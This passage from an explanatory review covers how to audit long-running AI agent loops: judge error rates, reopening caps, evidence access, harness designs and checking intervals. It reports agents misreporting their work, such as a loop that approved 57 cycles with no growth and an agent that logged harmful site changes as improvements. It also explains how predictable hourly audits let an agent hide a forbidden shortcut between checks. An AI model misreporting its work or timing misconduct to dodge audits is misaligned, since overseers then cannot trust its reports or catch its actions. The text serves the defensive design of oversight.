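The second set consisted of 24 backlogs of small jobs, such as repairing a file's metadata or checking a column in a table. The target was 3 to 20 jobs, and a job counted only after a program had accepted it. Here the tracking controller recorded each job's status and steered the agent back to unfinished jobs. In both sets, Cai and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 in each of two agent programs, and the table gives the range across these six combinations.

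| Controller | Retrieval tasks completed | Duplicate submissions in retrieval | Backlogs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3–31% | 11–88% | 0% |
| Gated | 3–47% | 22–88% | 0% |
| Tracking | 69–78% | 0% | 25–50% |

Gating brought little improvement in retrieval. In LangGraph, one of the two agent programs, it raised GPT-4.1's success by 8.3 percentage points (95 percent interval −2.8 to 22.2), while the tracking controller raised it by 41.7 points (27.8 to 58.3). With GPT-5.4, gating kept the agents working but increased the share of duplicate submissions in both programs, from 11 to 22 percent in one and from 66 to 74 percent in the other.

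On the backlogs, every gated run used up its budget without reaching the target. Gating prevented premature stops, but the agents spent the extra steps on loops such as inspecting the same file again or never submitting a result. The tracking controller completed 50 percent of the backlogs with GPT-4.1-mini, 29 percent with GPT-4.1 and 25 percent with GPT-5.4.

### What PushBench measures

Part of the improvement came from the tracking controller doing work the agent would otherwise have to do. Cai and colleagues tested the controller's components with GPT-4.1 on the retrieval tasks. Removing duplicates did not raise the success rate above what gating achieved, but remembering search pages raised it to 44 percent. The full controller reached 72 percent by adding a buffer that turns items already seen in the search results into submissions. GPT-4.1-mini also reached 72 percent with the full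 controller but at most 8 percent without it, which suggests that the controller was more responsible for the result than the model.

GPT-5.4 got no backlog jobs accepted under the standard or gated controller, although some backlogs required only three. An agent that loses count should still complete a few jobs, so the model probably had trouble with the workflow itself. A further test on small software repairs supports this interpretation. The two simple agent programs completed none of the tasks without tracking and 38 to 42 percent with it, while Aider, an established coding agent, completed 92 percent with or without it.

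An agent's own memory can sometimes replace tracking by the controller. With GPT-5.4, two agents with general-purpose memory completed 72 percent of the retrieval tasks under the standard controller, about as many as with tracking. On the backlogs, the memory agent Letta reached 50 percent with GPT-4.1 and 46 percent with GPT-5.4, well above the tracking controller's results for those models. Memory helped much less with GPT-4.1-mini, with which the two memory agents completed 0 and 6 percent of the retrieval tasks.

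Cai and colleagues also tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, on the larger retrieval tasks. Each completed 7 of 9 tasks that required 50 items, but only 3 of 9 that required 100. Prompting them to keep a checklist of accepted items, searched pages and the remaining count did not change the number of successes. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent interval for the 3 of 9 result is wide, from about 7 to 70 percent. Both developers have since released newer models.

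PushBench gives good reason to include the state of the work in a reopening message. For example, the loop could tell the agent that basins 1 to 27 have passed, that basin 28 is next, and that its last test failed because rainfall data was missing. This is more useful than "Continue until all forty basins pass", which leaves the agent to work out what remains. The same information can serve as the handover if the loop starts a fresh agent.

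This only works when an auditor can verify progress during the run, as when a loop counts the basins that have passed a test. An open-ended search, such as one for a better flow equation, has no equivalent count, so the message might instead list the kinds of equation the agent has not tried.

### Why reopenings need a cap

Every reopening leads to another check, and judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly refuses 30 percent of finished runs, and its errors are independent from one check to the next. The expected number of needless reopenings per finished run is

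0.3 + 0.3² + 0.3³ + … = 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43.

Now suppose the same judge wrongly passes unfinished work 25 percent of the time. If the agent submits an unchanged result five times, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76.

These rates are invented but not especially pessimistic. The judge that Liu tested against evidence-carrying termination rejected half of the properly supported snapshots and accepted about a fifth of the faulty ones. With the invented rates, the number of checks affects the two errors as follows.

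| Checks allowed | Finished run refused every time | Unchanged, unfinished result passed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 25% |
| 2 | 9% | 44% |
| 3 | 3% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 76% |

Allowing more checks makes it more likely that a mistaken refusal of a finished run will be corrected, but also that unfinished work will be accepted. The monitor can avoid much of this tradeoff by not judging the same evidence twice. It could store a hash of the relevant result files with each refusal and let the refusal stand until those files change. If the agent believes the auditor was wrong, the monitor can send the case to a different one.

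A judge's errors will rarely be independent, because whatever misled it on the first check is still there on the second. In the extreme case, the judge always gives the same verdict on the same evidence. Repeated checks then give an unfinished result no extra chance of passing, but the 30 percent of finished runs that the judge misreads will never pass either. Without a cap, the loop would keep reopening those runs until the budget ran out. With a cap of four reopenings, they would add an average of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 needless reopenings per finished run.

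Reopening a run needlessly can also damage the result, as later moves did in some Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench runs, so the monitor should save the current version before it sends the agent back to work. If the run reaches its cap, the loop should mark it for human review and include the saved versions and the judge's reasons, since the reviewer may find that the first version was fine.

The cap should count only refusals without verified progress. If the agent completes the forty basins in small batches and tries to stop after each, a limit of four reopenings would end a productive run. The monitor could reset the count whenever another basin passes, and stop after three refusals in a row with no new pass. The run would still need a separate limit on total hours, because an agent that completes one basin every two hours would take more than three days to finish.

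## What must the auditor be able to see?

A cap on reopenings limits the damage from a judge's mistake but doesn't correct it. To correct it, an operator can look for a better judge or give the judge better evidence.

In the overnight run on forty river basins, much of the evidence that could contradict the agent is outside the transcript.

| The agent's claim | What could contradict it | Where to find it |
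|---|---|---|
| All forty basins passed the test | Missing or outdated results for some basins | The result files |
| The forecast service now runs the new model | The version number that the service returns | The live system |
| Flood forecasts will improve | Gauge readings from after the change | The river |

An auditor with the right access can check the result files and the live service immediately. Even a complete copy of every file would not show whether forecasts will improve, because that depends on what the river does. In Advani's tests, judges that read only transcripts struggled with claims about the state of a database, and the evaluator behind Claude Code's /goal command also reads only transcripts.

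### Three evaluators for one signup page

Park and Choi tested how much the evidence matters when the goal is an effect on the world. Their agent edited a small website to get more visitors to sign up. It could change the landing page, the signup steps and the marketing text.

After each change to the site, a visitor simulator read four properties: whether the page had a clear signup button, how large the page was, how many steps the process took and how long the text was. It combined these into a probability of signing up and counted how many of a fixed group of simulated visitors did so. The random numbers stayed the same throughout a run, so the count changed only because of changes to the site.

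The agent had no network route to the simulator, so it could not look up or alter the signup count. Before each run, Park and Choi confirmed that the agent could not fetch a secret string from the simulator. They also searched the agent's output for that string after every cycle and never found it.

In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and an evaluator accepted or refused it. After a refusal, the site went back to the last accepted version and the agent received the reason. Park and Choi compared three evaluators.

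- **The agent's own claim.** This evaluator accepted any change that the agent had made and justified.
- **A judge.** A stronger model read the agent's summary, the full text of the files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its prompt told it to demand evidence, refuse by default and beware of decorative additions that make the page heavier.
- **Measured signups.** This evaluator accepted a change only if the simulator counted more signups than before.

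Each evaluator controlled three runs of six cycles. The agent was the same throughout, and the site started with an average of 33.3 signups.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted per run | Acceptances that brought no gain | Real improvements refused | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's claim | 6.0 | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 3.0 | 44% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
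| Measured signups | 2.7 | 0% | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56 percent of its changes brought none. In one run where the agent judged its own changes, removing two steps raised signups from 33 to 47, a better headline and a clear button raised them to 95, and removing email verification raised them to 104. The agent then added customer praise, an email field and a named testimonial. Each addition lowered signups, which ended at 91, but the agent recorded all six changes as improvements.

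The judge was stricter, but it made mistakes in both directions. It accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, and signups fell by 23. Because it suspected broken links, it refused two rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 signups. Its reasons were sensible by the usual standards of web design. The judge could work out the size of the page from the files, but it had read nothing that showed how strongly these visitors would react to a larger page.

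### What the rule guarantees and what the experiment measured

Some figures in the table follow from the rules and would be the same in any experiment. An evaluator that accepts only measured gains can't accept a loss or refuse a gain, so it always ends at the highest level it reached. An evaluator that accepts everything has an error rate equal to the agent's share of useless changes. Park and Choi acknowledge that the zero for measured signups is not evidence for their argument.

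The judge's measured errors come from very few decisions. It accepted nine changes, four of them harmful, and refused three of the eight real improvements. The 95 percent interval for its 44 percent error rate among accepted changes runs from about 14 to 79 percent, even if the cycles are treated as independent. An evaluator that picked nine of the eighteen changes at random would do at least as well about a third of the time. The experiment shows that this judge made serious mistakes, but it can't establish whether the judge was better than chance.

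The three runs with measured signups ended at 130, 117 and 92, and Park and Choi do not claim that the order of the three evaluators would hold in a larger study. They also changed their definition of an error after drafting their plan. The draft counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, which would have given all three evaluators an error rate of zero. They disclose the change and report both versions. The new definition makes more sense because accepting a harmful change is worse than accepting a useless one.

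Three further runs tested whether the agent had benefited from seeing the signup figures in its feedback. In these runs, the agent learned only whether the evaluator had accepted its change. They ended with an average of 110.0 signups, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. So few runs could have missed a moderate benefit from the figures. Still, the result suggests that an agent can make progress without seeing the details of the hidden test, which is encouraging for designers who want to keep a loop's test data independent.

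### The same judge with a visible target

Park and Choi also gave the evaluators a task where the files contained everything needed for a verdict. The site had to include a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three specified steps and 40 to 80 words of text. All evaluators received this list.

The judge's error rate fell from 44 percent to zero. It accepted every change that met another requirement and refused the rest. When the agent judged its own changes, it still accepted useless ones half the time, because nothing in that setup compared its claims with the list of requirements.

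The contrast supports Park and Choi's view that the judge failed on the first task because it lacked information. But the second task was also much easier, since counting steps and words takes little judgement. A closer comparison would keep the original task and show the judge the measured signups, or tell it how the simulator weighs the four properties. If its errors then disappeared, missing information would clearly be the cause.

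Park and Choi conclude that a stronger judge is not enough when success depends on the world outside the transcript. This is plausible, but they tested only one judge on one invented population of visitors. A judge can't work out the weights someone chose for a simulator from general knowledge about people. That knowledge might help it predict real visitors, though probably not well enough. Park and Choi cite research on online experiments in which, by some reports, about two thirds of ideas that experts considered promising failed to improve the result.

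Real measurements are noisy and arrive late. Suppose a website gets about 100 signups a day with ordinary random variation. The difference between two days then has a standard deviation of about 14, so a change that really loses six signups a day would look like an improvement about a third of the time. The hydrology group may wait years for the next large flood. For such goals, the nightly audit has to rely on historical data that the agent has not seen, and measured outcomes can correct decisions later.

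### Fifty-seven approvals and no growth

Park and Choi designed the experiment after observing a loop that ran on a consumer web service for about six weeks and 61 cycles. The loop judged its own cycles and accepted any that produced a new way of analysing the problem. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated. Over the same period, arrivals, signups, payments and search listings were zero or flat.

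The agent noticed the lack of growth, but its analysis of the stagnation counted as new analysis, so the cycle passed. The operators then had a separate process decide whether each cycle passed. That process read the outside records and required results, or at least evidence of shipped work, such as a live page. In the next cycles, the agent shifted from analysis to releasing changes.

This was one anonymous deployment, and the operators changed both the evaluator and the definition of success. An outside evaluator that still rewarded new analysis would presumably have approved the same cycles. Park and Choi use the case to motivate their experiment, and they describe an improvement in the agent's behaviour, not in signups.

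### Letting the judge inspect files and systems

Many tasks leave their result in files or applications, where a judge can inspect it directly. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how this access affects judging. They collected 516 recorded results from 155 tasks, including web research, database changes and office documents. For the database and office tasks, they replayed the recorded actions to recreate the final state of the system, then let a judge inspect it with tools.

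The measure was F1, which is high only if a judge's "success" verdicts are usually right and it finds most of the real successes. A judge that passed everything would score 67 out of 100 if half the results were successes.

| Judge | F1 without access | F1 with access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not tested |

Access added about 13 points for both models that had it, with the largest gains on office documents. The choice of model also mattered, since Gemini 3 Pro scored higher without access than GPT-5-mini did with it. Shi and colleagues nevertheless say that their judges with access consistently beat the best ones without. More reasoning did not reliably make up for a lack of access or a weaker model. GPT-5-mini improved from 72.4 to 76.0 when it moved from low to medium reasoning effort, then fell to 73.8 at high effort.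 These models date from 2025, so current judges would probably score higher, but comparing the same model with and without access is still informative.

If a program can check the result, it will usually do better than a model judge. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a test environment for agents that operate desktop software, programs that read the exact state of the applications agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks. A model judge that searched the record of the run for evidence agreed on 95. Some results looked right on the screen but were slightly wrong in the application.

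The auditor may also need to see more than the final state. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, compared judging methods on 931 phone-agent runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, a method that showed the last screen and its list of interface elements was right 76.4 percent of the time. A simple method that showed up to 48 screenshots from the whole run was right 90.8 percent of the time. Judges that concentrated on the last screen missed tasks the agent had completed earlier in the run.

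More screenshots did not always improve accuracy. At roughly equal cost, 16 sharper screenshots gave 91.2 percent accuracy, compared with 86.6 percent for 192 blurry ones. For the river model, a good selection might be the original scores, the test results for each basin and the final files, without hours of unrelated output.

### The auditor in LongHorizon-Harness

*LongHorizon-Harness* makes inspection of the system part of every round. It divides the work among three roles, all of which are language models.

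1. The manager reads the original task and a record of what is already known and done. It chooses one subtask and writes down how to tell when it is complete. The manager can't see or change the system itself.
2. The executor starts with a fresh context and does the subtask, for up to 30 minutes. It returns a short report, and the harness discards the rest of its transcript.
3. The auditor inspects the result with read-only tools, for up to five minutes. It can use the executor's report to find the relevant files, but it never sees the executor's reasoning. It notes what is complete, what is missing and whether anyone has tampered with the evidence.
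4. The manager updates the record from the audit and chooses the next subtask. The run can continue for up to 25 rounds.

Nothing can be marked as completed without a clean audit, even if the executor claims it is done. The harness also monitors the auditor. If the auditor changes a relevant file, its report can't count as proof of completion.

Suppose the executor reports that basins 1 to 10 have passed. The auditor opens the result files and finds no test output for basin 7. The manager records nine basins as completed and gives basin 7 to a new executor. Without the auditor's check, later work might have depended on a test that was never run.

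The same kind of error occurred in its tests, when the agent had to document a fault in Airflow, a program that schedules data processing. The agent saved a screenshot under the name of one view, but the image showed another. A check that the file existed would have passed. The auditor looked at the image and rejected it, and the manager assigned a new subtask to capture the correct view.

### How much of the gain comes from the auditor?

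The harness improved results considerably when its builders kept the model (Qwen 3.7-Plus) and the underlying agent program (Claude Code) the same.

| Benchmark | Claude Code alone | With LongHorizon-Harness | Tokens compared with Claude Code alone | Auditor's share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many | 19.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer | 38.1% |

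WeaveBench has 114 tasks that combine graphical programs with the command line. Terminal-Bench 2.1 uses only the command line, and hidden tests grade the results. The harness also raised the share of solved tasks on a third benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, from 2.8 to 8.3 percent, but it could use the command line, while the agent it was compared with could use only the graphical interface.

None of these figures measures the auditor's effect alone. The harness adds an auditor, a written record and fresh contexts together, and its builders did not test a version without the auditor. In one case, an agent without the harness retried an unresponsive dialog box for more than 400 steps, while the harness recorded the failure and moved on. A written record and a fresh context might have been enough to prevent those retries.

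Extra computation might explain part of the gain on WeaveBench, but it can't explain the gain on Terminal-Bench, where the harness used fewer tokens. The auditor used about 45 percent as many tokens on WeaveBench as Claude Code alone used for the whole task, and about 29 percent as many on Terminal-Bench. These token counts don't show what the runs would have achieved without the auditor.

The larger gain also warrants some caution because a model, Claude Opus 4.7, graded the WeaveBench runs. An auditor that requires clear screenshots may make that model more likely to pass a run, as well as improving the run itself.

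The results by task type are consistent with an auditor that helps when it can check the result. On Terminal-Bench, success rose from 59 to 89 percent in system administration, where an auditor can check whether a program is installed and running. It fell from 79 to 67 percent in data science, where the correct answer can depend on a hidden threshold. The builders note that the harness can confidently verify a wrong answer if it has misunderstood the task. These categories had only 27 and 24 runs, so chance may account for some of the difference.

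Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, found a similar pattern when they tested LongHorizon-Harness against a method of their own. Using three models, they also compared the harness with a simple agent that saw its full history. The harness changed the success rate by between −2 and +10 percentage points on two benchmarks where the agent carries out tasks, and by between −1 and +3 points on two diagnosis benchmarks, where the agent had to find the cause of a software failure or a patient's illness. An auditor can confirm that a file exists much more easily than that a suspicion has become more likely. Luo and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because they were promoting a competing system, but the explanation fits the results from Terminal-Bench.

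They did test their own system without its checker. The agent in that system keeps notes about the current state of the world, and the checker compares each update with the observations so far. It might flag, for example, notes that describe a microwave as both open and closed. Removing the checker lowered success by 2 to 15 points on simulated household tasks, by 7 to 12 points on the other set of practical tasks, and by less than one point on medical diagnosis.

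This checker has access only to the agent's own observations, and it can't overrule the agent. The transcript is therefore enough to catch some errors, especially when the agent's notes contradict its earlier tool results, but it can't reveal a fact that no tool has returned.

### When the outside measure is too narrow

Evidence from outside the transcript can also mislead. In Park and Choi's experiment, the agent removed email verification, and the simulator counted more signups because the process was shorter. The judge refused the change, saying it would inflate the number with unverified accounts. A real company would probably agree with the judge, but the experiment recorded the refusal as an error.

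Counting that refusal as correct would lower the judge's rate of refused improvements from three in eight to two in seven, or 29 percent. The other two refused rewrites had suspected broken links, which would not have reduced the simulator's count because it covered only its four properties. If the links were broken, the judge was right to refuse those rewrites too.

The operator could require both a measured gain and the judge's approval. In this experiment, that would have blocked the harmful changes, but also every other change the judge refused. A better solution is to add the missing condition to the contract, such as requiring a verified email address for every new account. The judge made no errors when it had a list of visible requirements, and a program could check this requirement. The operator could also count only verified accounts as signups. The judge can still look for problems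 that nobody listed, but its objections should go to a person rather than block the change automatically.

A rule that accepts only immediate gains also rejects maintenance that leaves the signup count unchanged and changes that pay off only after a second step. If an agent simplified the river model's code and the forecasts stayed as good as before, the rule would reject the change. The contract should therefore treat such work separately and require only that the results stay the same.

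### Do the agent and the auditor share blind spots?

An auditor that uses the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. Suppose the documentation for a river gauge is ambiguous, and the agent reads its values as feet when they are metres. The auditor may misread the page in the same way and approve the conversion. Comparing the converted values with those from a neighbouring gauge would expose the mistake, whichever model does the audit.

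An audit can help even when the auditor uses the same model as the agent it checks. In LongHorizon-Harness, the manager, executor and auditor normally used the same model, as did the checker and agent in Luo and colleagues' system. Both systems did better than an agent working alone. Neither study tried a different model as the auditor, so they don't show how many errors were missed because the model was shared.

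The phone-agent study gives indirect evidence by comparing two judge models. Wang and colleagues looked for runs that at least four of five judging methods misjudged when using the same model, and found 48 for GPT-5-mini and 78 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs accepted | 18 | 71 | 17 |
| Successful runs refused | 30 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 48 | 78 | 22 |

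The two models share only 22 hard cases, but their errors overlap heavily where it matters most for an unattended loop, in accepting failed runs. Qwen accepted 17 of the 18 failed runs that GPT-5-mini accepted, whereas unrelated errors would produce an overlap of about three among the study's 439 failed runs. Adding Qwen as a second judge would therefore have done little for an operator who already used GPT-5-mini. Adding GPT-5-mini to Qwen would have helped much more, since 54 of the 71 failed runs that Qwen accepted were not among GPT-5-mini's hard cases.

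A second model is therefore most useful when it catches errors that the first one misses, as in Song's document reviews. An operator can test this by giving both models a set of results with known faults and counting how many faults each one catches that the other misses.

Some errors that judges share come from the evidence rather than the model. With both models, judges sometimes accepted a run because the screen looked right, without checking the answer it showed. Another model looking at the same screen can easily make the same mistake. Park and Choi's judge was a stronger model than the agent but still accepted harmful changes when it could not see their effect.

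A direct test of shared blind spots would compare how often a judge accepts faulty work from its own model with how often it accepts equally faulty work from other models. The phone-agent data would suit this test because GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B also produced some of the runs. The runs would need to be matched by task difficulty, since a model that fails only on hard tasks makes mistakes that are harder to find.

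## How often should the loop check, and when is it worth the cost?

Every audit uses time and money that could have gone into the work, so a loop can't inspect everything all the time. But if it checks too rarely, the agent may spend hours building on a candidate that an audit would have demoted. The right frequency depends on how long an audit takes, how often the agent accepts a bad candidate, and how much of the later work uses that candidate.

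### What triggers a check

Srinivasan and Paragiri's monitor starts an audit when an evaluation has finished and its result files have stopped changing. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a similar check for data-processing agents, which takes less compute because a program applies fixed rules after every execution instead of calling a model. The program warns if a step has removed 30 percent of a table's rows. It treats a loss of 90 percent as critical because, in development tests, later agents always gave wrong answers after losses that large.

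Checks triggered by new results run when there is something to inspect, but they don't run at all if nothing finishes. In the overnight run on forty river basins, a test that never ran on nine of them produces no result files for those nine, so it triggers no audit. A scheduled check would show that the nine basins still have no results. It would also find an agent that has spent the past hour retrying one command. But its timing doesn't depend on the state of the work, so it may read a half-written file or find that nothing has changed.

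Checks at random times are harder to prepare for than scheduled ones. If the agent can see from its transcript that audits come on the hour, it could use a forbidden shortcut at ten past and remove it at half past, and no audit would find it. If audits come at random with the same average frequency, each 20-minute shortcut has a 28 percent chance of overlapping with one, and the agent can't tell which moments are safe. Predictable timing can also mislead the auditor when the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because the agent may have learned to tidy its files before each hourly check, so the auditor sees them only when they are tidy.

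However, random audits take longer than regular ones to find lasting faults. Such a fault goes unnoticed for an average of 30 minutes with hourly audits and 60 minutes with random audits at the same average rate. The delay is longer with random audits because a fault is more likely to begin in a long gap between audits than in a short one.

| Trigger | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Finished evidence | Bad candidates soon after their tests end | Tests that never ran, agents that are stuck |
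| Clock | Stalls and missing results | Faults that appear and disappear between checks |
| Random times | Some of those short-lived faults | Faults that fall into a long gap by chance |

The triggers work well together. For the river model, a script could check the scores after every test and look for stalls once an hour, with a few full audits at random times.

### A simple checking interval

A short calculation gives a sensible interval between regular audits. Let *C* be the length of an audit in minutes, *T* the working time between audits, and *r* the number of bad acceptances per minute. A bad acceptance is a candidate that the run accepted but an audit would demote.

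If the agent waits during each audit, it loses *C* minutes for every *T* minutes of work, or *C*/*T* per minute. A bad acceptance falls on average halfway through an interval, so the agent builds on it for *T*/2 minutes before the next audit exposes it. This costs another *rT*/2 per minute. The total overhead is

*C*/*T* + *rT*/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

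*T* = √(2*C*/*r*).

If each audit takes 6 minutes and one bad acceptance occurs every 300 minutes, the best interval between audits is √(2 × 6 × 300) = 60 minutes. The overhead is then 20 percent, half from audits and half from lost work.

| Minutes between audits | Time spent on audits | Work lost | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 40% | 2.5% | 42.5% |
| 30 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 60 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
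| 120 | 5% | 20% | 25% |

The hydrology group needs only a rough estimate of *r*, because the overhead changes slowly near the best interval. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of four, the interval is wrong by a factor of two, and the overhead rises from 20 to 25 percent.

The formula makes several assumptions:

- Bad acceptances come at random, at a steady rate, and rarely twice in one interval.
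- Every audit takes the same time, finds every bad acceptance and condemns nothing good.
- The loop has saved the last sound version, so the agent loses only the work built on the bad candidate.
- Lost time is the only damage.

The assumption that audits are perfect is the least realistic. If each audit finds a bad acceptance only half the time, the agent builds on it for one extra interval on average, so the loss is 3*T*/2 instead of *T*/2. The best interval falls to √(6 × 300 / 1.5), or about 35 minutes, and the overhead rises to about 35 percent.

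That result holds only if a second check has an independent chance of finding a fault the first one missed. As with repeated judgements of an unchanged result, an auditor that misses a fault once may miss it every time. If it can never detect half of the bad acceptances, checking more often won't help with those. The interval should then depend only on the detectable half, which occur once every 600 minutes, and it grows to about 85 minutes. So the same 50 percent detection rate can justify checking more often or less often, depending on whether the auditor's misses vary from check to check or are always the same.

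Each audit may also require more reading as the run gets longer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that if a monitor rereads the whole transcript at every check, the total amount it reads grows with the square of the run's length. In an eight-hour run with hourly audits, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 hours of transcript. Half-hourly audits raise that to 68 hours. An auditor that reads only the new material and a summary of what it has already checked avoids most of this rereading.

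### From computer crashes to agents

The formula comes from Young's 1974 paper *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, which calculates how often a program should save its state (a checkpoint) so that it doesn't have to start over after a crash. In that setting, *C* corresponds to the time needed to save and 1/*r* to the average time between failures. For an IBM 360/50 installation that took 15 seconds to save and failed about every 14.7 hours, Young found that the best interval was 21 minutes.

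The square root is an approximation for cases where saving takes much less time than the time between failures. With the river numbers, it gives 60 minutes and Young's original equation gives 56, so the approximation makes little difference there.

Young also assumed that operators notice a failure when it happens. They do notice a crash, but a bad acceptance may sit undetected in the files for hours. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied such errors in supercomputers. They found that a delay in detecting errors increases the time lost to each one but doesn't change the best interval between checkpoints, provided the system keeps enough old checkpoints. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, conclude instead that when detection takes very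 long, the interval should be at least as long as the delay.

Aupy and colleagues also considered systems where verification takes much longer than saving, as is usual for an agent. Copying a model file takes seconds, while auditing it takes minutes. They propose saving several times between verifications and verifying immediately before the last save, so that one copy in every cycle is known to be good. If a check fails, the loop can search the intermediate copies for the point where the fault entered.

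Without those copies, the agent has to redo everything since the last successful audit. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the best interval for this case. If *c* is the number of model calls a check takes and *e* is the chance of an error at each step, the best number of steps between checks is approximately √(*c*/*e*). The factor of 2 disappears because each error now wipes out the whole interval's work instead of half of it. With the river numbers, the interval becomes 42 minutes and the overhead 28 percent, so saving intermediate versions lowers the overhead by 8 percentage points.

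Zhao and colleagues tested their version on GPT-6 Astra with 16-step chains of arithmetic, in which the model got 4.9 percent of steps wrong. They fixed their forecasts before running the main tests. For a check equivalent to 0.874 of a model call, the rule chose to check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this policy used the equivalent of 25.2 model calls per chain, exactly as forecast, which was the lowest of any policy that met the reliability target. One chain failed. When they counted each check as 1, 4 and 16 calls, the best of the intervals they tried were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as forecast.

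These were favourable conditions, because a program checked the arithmetic perfectly and every step was alike. Even so, some points in the chains were much more error-prone than others. A research agent is probably less regular. It may accept nothing for three hours and then five candidates in twenty minutes. That is a good reason to trigger checks mainly on finished evidence and use the formula to decide how many results may pass between full audits.

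The formula also overstates the loss when much of the later work doesn't depend on the bad candidate. If only a third of the work done since a bad snowmelt equation must be discarded, the same reasoning suggests checking about every 104 minutes. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) describes it as an open question whether the classic formula is accurate for systems that undo only the dependent work.

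### Should the agent wait for the verdict?

The 20 percent overhead includes the time the agent spends waiting for audits. The agent could instead keep working while the auditor inspects a saved copy, but if the audit fails, it also loses the work it did in the meantime. With hourly audits and one bad acceptance every 300 minutes, about one audit in five leads to a demotion. Continuing to work therefore wastes an average of 1.2 minutes per audit, while waiting wastes 6, so the overhead falls from 20 to 12 percent. The auditor uses as much computation as before.

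*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for tasks that a planner has divided into steps. The system runs the next steps while a verifier checks an earlier one. If the verifier changes the result, the system returns to the checked step and discards any later work that depended on the old result. Compared with waiting at every check, this cut the average time to a fully verified result by 22 percent on instruction-following tasks, 31 percent on mathematics and 49 percent on coding.

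The expected waste from running ahead is

(1 − *m*) × the cost of the steps that ran ahead,

where *m* is the chance that the verifier leaves the result unchanged. In many of Ro and colleagues' tests *m* was above 0.6, but for some verifiers on tool-use tasks it fell to between 0.10 and 0.13. If the next steps cost $2, the average waste is $0.40 at *m* = 0.8 and $1.80 at *m* = 0.1. An agent whose candidates usually fail the audit should wait.

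Ro and colleagues also tried to save later work when the verifier had only reworded a result, by keeping the later steps if a program scored the two texts as similar enough. On code and mathematics, this similarity predicted no better than chance whether the two answers were equivalent, so the system discards all the later steps in those tasks. Similarly, when a loop demotes a flow equation, the text of the new equation doesn't show whether later changes will survive, so the loop has to test them again. The experiments used small models, mainly Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so the percentages are only a guide.

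*interwhen* (2026) applies the same idea within a single answer. It runs its verifiers alongside the model's reasoning so they can steer the reasoning before it finishes.

Some actions should still wait for the audit's verdict. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a check after execution can't prevent harm done during execution. The river agent can safely develop its next equation during an audit because the loop can delete that equation later. But the agent should not send a new model to the live flood-warning service until the model has passed the audit.

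### Anthropic's three-agent harness

The cost figures so far come mostly from formulas and short tasks. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) reports what a thorough evaluator cost in an Anthropic system that built whole applications over several hours.

The system divides the work among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator writes the application, originally in stages called sprints. An evaluator opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades it for depth, function, appearance and code quality. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator negotiated in writing what would count as done. If any grade was below its threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

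In the first test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to build a program for making retro video games. A single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games did not work: characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to input. The harness produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although its physics were rough and one level had a wall too high to jump over.

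In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran went through several rounds of reading its logs, looking for verdicts that seemed wrong, and changing its instructions before the grading was reasonable. Even then, the evaluator missed layout problems and bugs in features that took several clicks to reach. An operator who adds a model as an auditor should budget for this tuning as well as for the tokens.

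The harness was slow and expensive, so Rajasekaran then tried to simplify it. The first attempt removed too much at once and could not match the earlier results, so Rajasekaran began removing one part at a time. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which could work coherently for over two hours without sprints. Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator, which had graded them, to the end of the build.

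The simplified harness took about four hours and $124 to build a music production program for the browser. In its first report, the evaluator found that users could not move clips along the timeline and that the instruments and effects had no proper controls. In its second, it found that the record button did not record anything. The specification had explicitly required these features. But the evaluator could not hear, so it was of little use for judging the music.

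Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only when the task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone. Building these applications was near that limit for Opus 4.5, and the evaluator found important faults throughout. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator was unnecessary for much of the work but still helped with the hardest parts.

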